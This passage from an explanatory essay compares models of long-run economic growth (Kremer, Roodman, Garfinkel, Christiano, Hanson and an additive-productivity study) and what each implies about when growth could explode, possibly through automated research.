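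The early population figures are weak evidence of acceleration, because changing one of them can reverse the trend. In the series that Kremer used, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to 1,130 years afterward. If there were really 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more, the doubling time rose from about 1,670 years to 2,040. An error of that size is well within the 75% uncertainty that Roodman uses for that date.

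Roodman's checks, which raised or lowered all the early figures together, do not remove this problem. Growth was certainly slow in ancient times and fast in modern times, and that contrast produces a positive $B$ whether growth rose gradually or in a single jump.

Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if more recent data supply one of its parameters. This is easy to reproduce with the research equation used earlier, $\dot A/A = \delta P^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which allows ideas to get harder to find. In Kremer's model it gives

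$$B = \lambda - \beta f$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the land share is a third and there is no such difficulty ($\beta = 0$), $B$ is one. If $\beta$ is instead 3.1, the modern US estimate, $B$ is slightly below zero and growth does not accelerate. But research in modern laboratories may not be a good guide to how farmers improved their crops.

### The replies, and the case for phases

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $B$ equals one, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also asked for an explicit statistical model of the alternative, because almost any curve fits if nobody specifies what the errors should look like.

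The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel, agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But discarding them removes some of the evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbolic curve would imply. A model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. In Christiano's list of doublings, the ones ending between 1765 and 1975 took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. That looks like continuing acceleration, and Hanson's version with three modes can match it only by stretching the industrial transition over four centuries.

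Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy need not follow a tidy curve. Crops from the Americas also raised population after 1500, which may have been a one-off. His case for phases rested mainly on how different the economies were. Farmers could accumulate animals and tools in a way that wandering foragers could not, and industrial economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano objected that if many separate causes raised growth at different times, overall growth would rise smoothly.

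Both sides have a point, but Roodman's tests seem to favour at least some role for phases. An uninterrupted acceleration with constant parameters fits neither the nineteenth century nor the period since 1960. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he is less convinced by Hanson's sum of exponentials, because it implies that the processes behind every later revolution already existed two million years ago and were too small to notice.

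### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Both readings assume that growth within a period is at least exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions this for total factor productivity. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones whose models appeared earlier.) The paper compares a model in which productivity rises by a roughly constant percentage each year with one in which it rises by a roughly constant amount.

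In the United States, productivity has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only about half as much once productivity had doubled. When both models use data up to 1983 to forecast the next 36 years, the exponential one greatly overshoots and the additive one stays close. Starting from a 90% weight on the exponential model in 1890, Jones and colleagues end up with nearly all the weight on the additive one. It also forecasts better in 22 of 23 countries. (The exception is Ireland in the text and Greece in the table.)

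The yearly gain does sometimes jump. In the United States, it rose by a factor of about three and a half between the 1930s and 1950. Jones and colleagues also cite evidence of three periods of nearly linear growth at the technological frontier, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and since then. Neither of their models could have predicted the jump in the 1930s.

If productivity rises by the same amount each year, a growth mode has no fixed doubling time, which complicates Hanson's method. Suppose productivity now grows at 1% a year, capital's share is a third and population is constant. Output per person then grows at 1.5%. At a constant rate it would double every 46 years, but with constant yearly gains in productivity the next three doublings take 59, 93 and 148 years. Six doublings take 1,500 years instead of 277. Counting doublings to date the next transition could therefore put it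 many centuries away, and the measured speed-up between two modes would depend on when in each mode growth was measured.

The finding is less of a problem for the loop between people and ideas. If each person adds a constant amount to technology, whatever its level, $\beta$ is one and Kremer's model gives a $B$ of two thirds, close to Roodman's estimate. The yearly gain, though, has stayed roughly constant since 1950 while research effort has grown enormously. If more researchers do not raise the gain, more AI researchers might not either. But the comparison covers only two simple models and a period in which people did the research, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a model with milder acceleration.

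### Dates, warning and speed

The table compares what each reading implies if the past pattern continues. The first two rows use Roodman's $B$ of 0.55.

| Reading | Growth passes 30% a year | Time from 6% to 30% | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration, as Roodman fitted it | About 2041 | 24 years | Keeps rising until something outside the model stops it |
| Smooth acceleration from growth of 3.1% in 2026 | About 2079 | 24 years | The same |
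| Regular modes (Hanson) | Within about a century | About 4 years | Output doubles every few weeks |
| Irregular phases (Garfinkel) | No date | Unknown | Unknown |
| Additive productivity | Not without a new jump | Unknown | The last US jump raised yearly gains 3.5-fold |

Christiano sketches a similar smooth path, in which the economy doubles in 20 years, then in 10, 5, 2 and 1, but he has little idea whether the sequence starts in 2025, 2045 or 2075. Cold Takes points out that Hanson's modes also lead to a dramatic change within a century or so, so the choice between the first three rows affects how much warning we would get more than whether growth explodes.

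Even if past growth followed a smooth law, the transition may not be gradual. In Christiano's example, an automated sector doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. World growth could therefore rise quickly without any sudden change in that sector.

The formula's prediction of infinite output also doesn't have to mean a boom. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy depletes to a version of the model with several inputs, output took off as before, then collapsed to almost nothing.

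The existing data cannot settle which reading is right. Data from before 1500 are too poor to distinguish gradual acceleration from a jump. Data since 1960 count against uninterrupted acceleration, but a feedback loop that broke when birth rates fell would produce the same slowdown as a mature industrial phase. Future growth would be more informative, because the growth rate would take about 12 years to rise from 6% to 10% on the smooth path but less than three on Hanson's.
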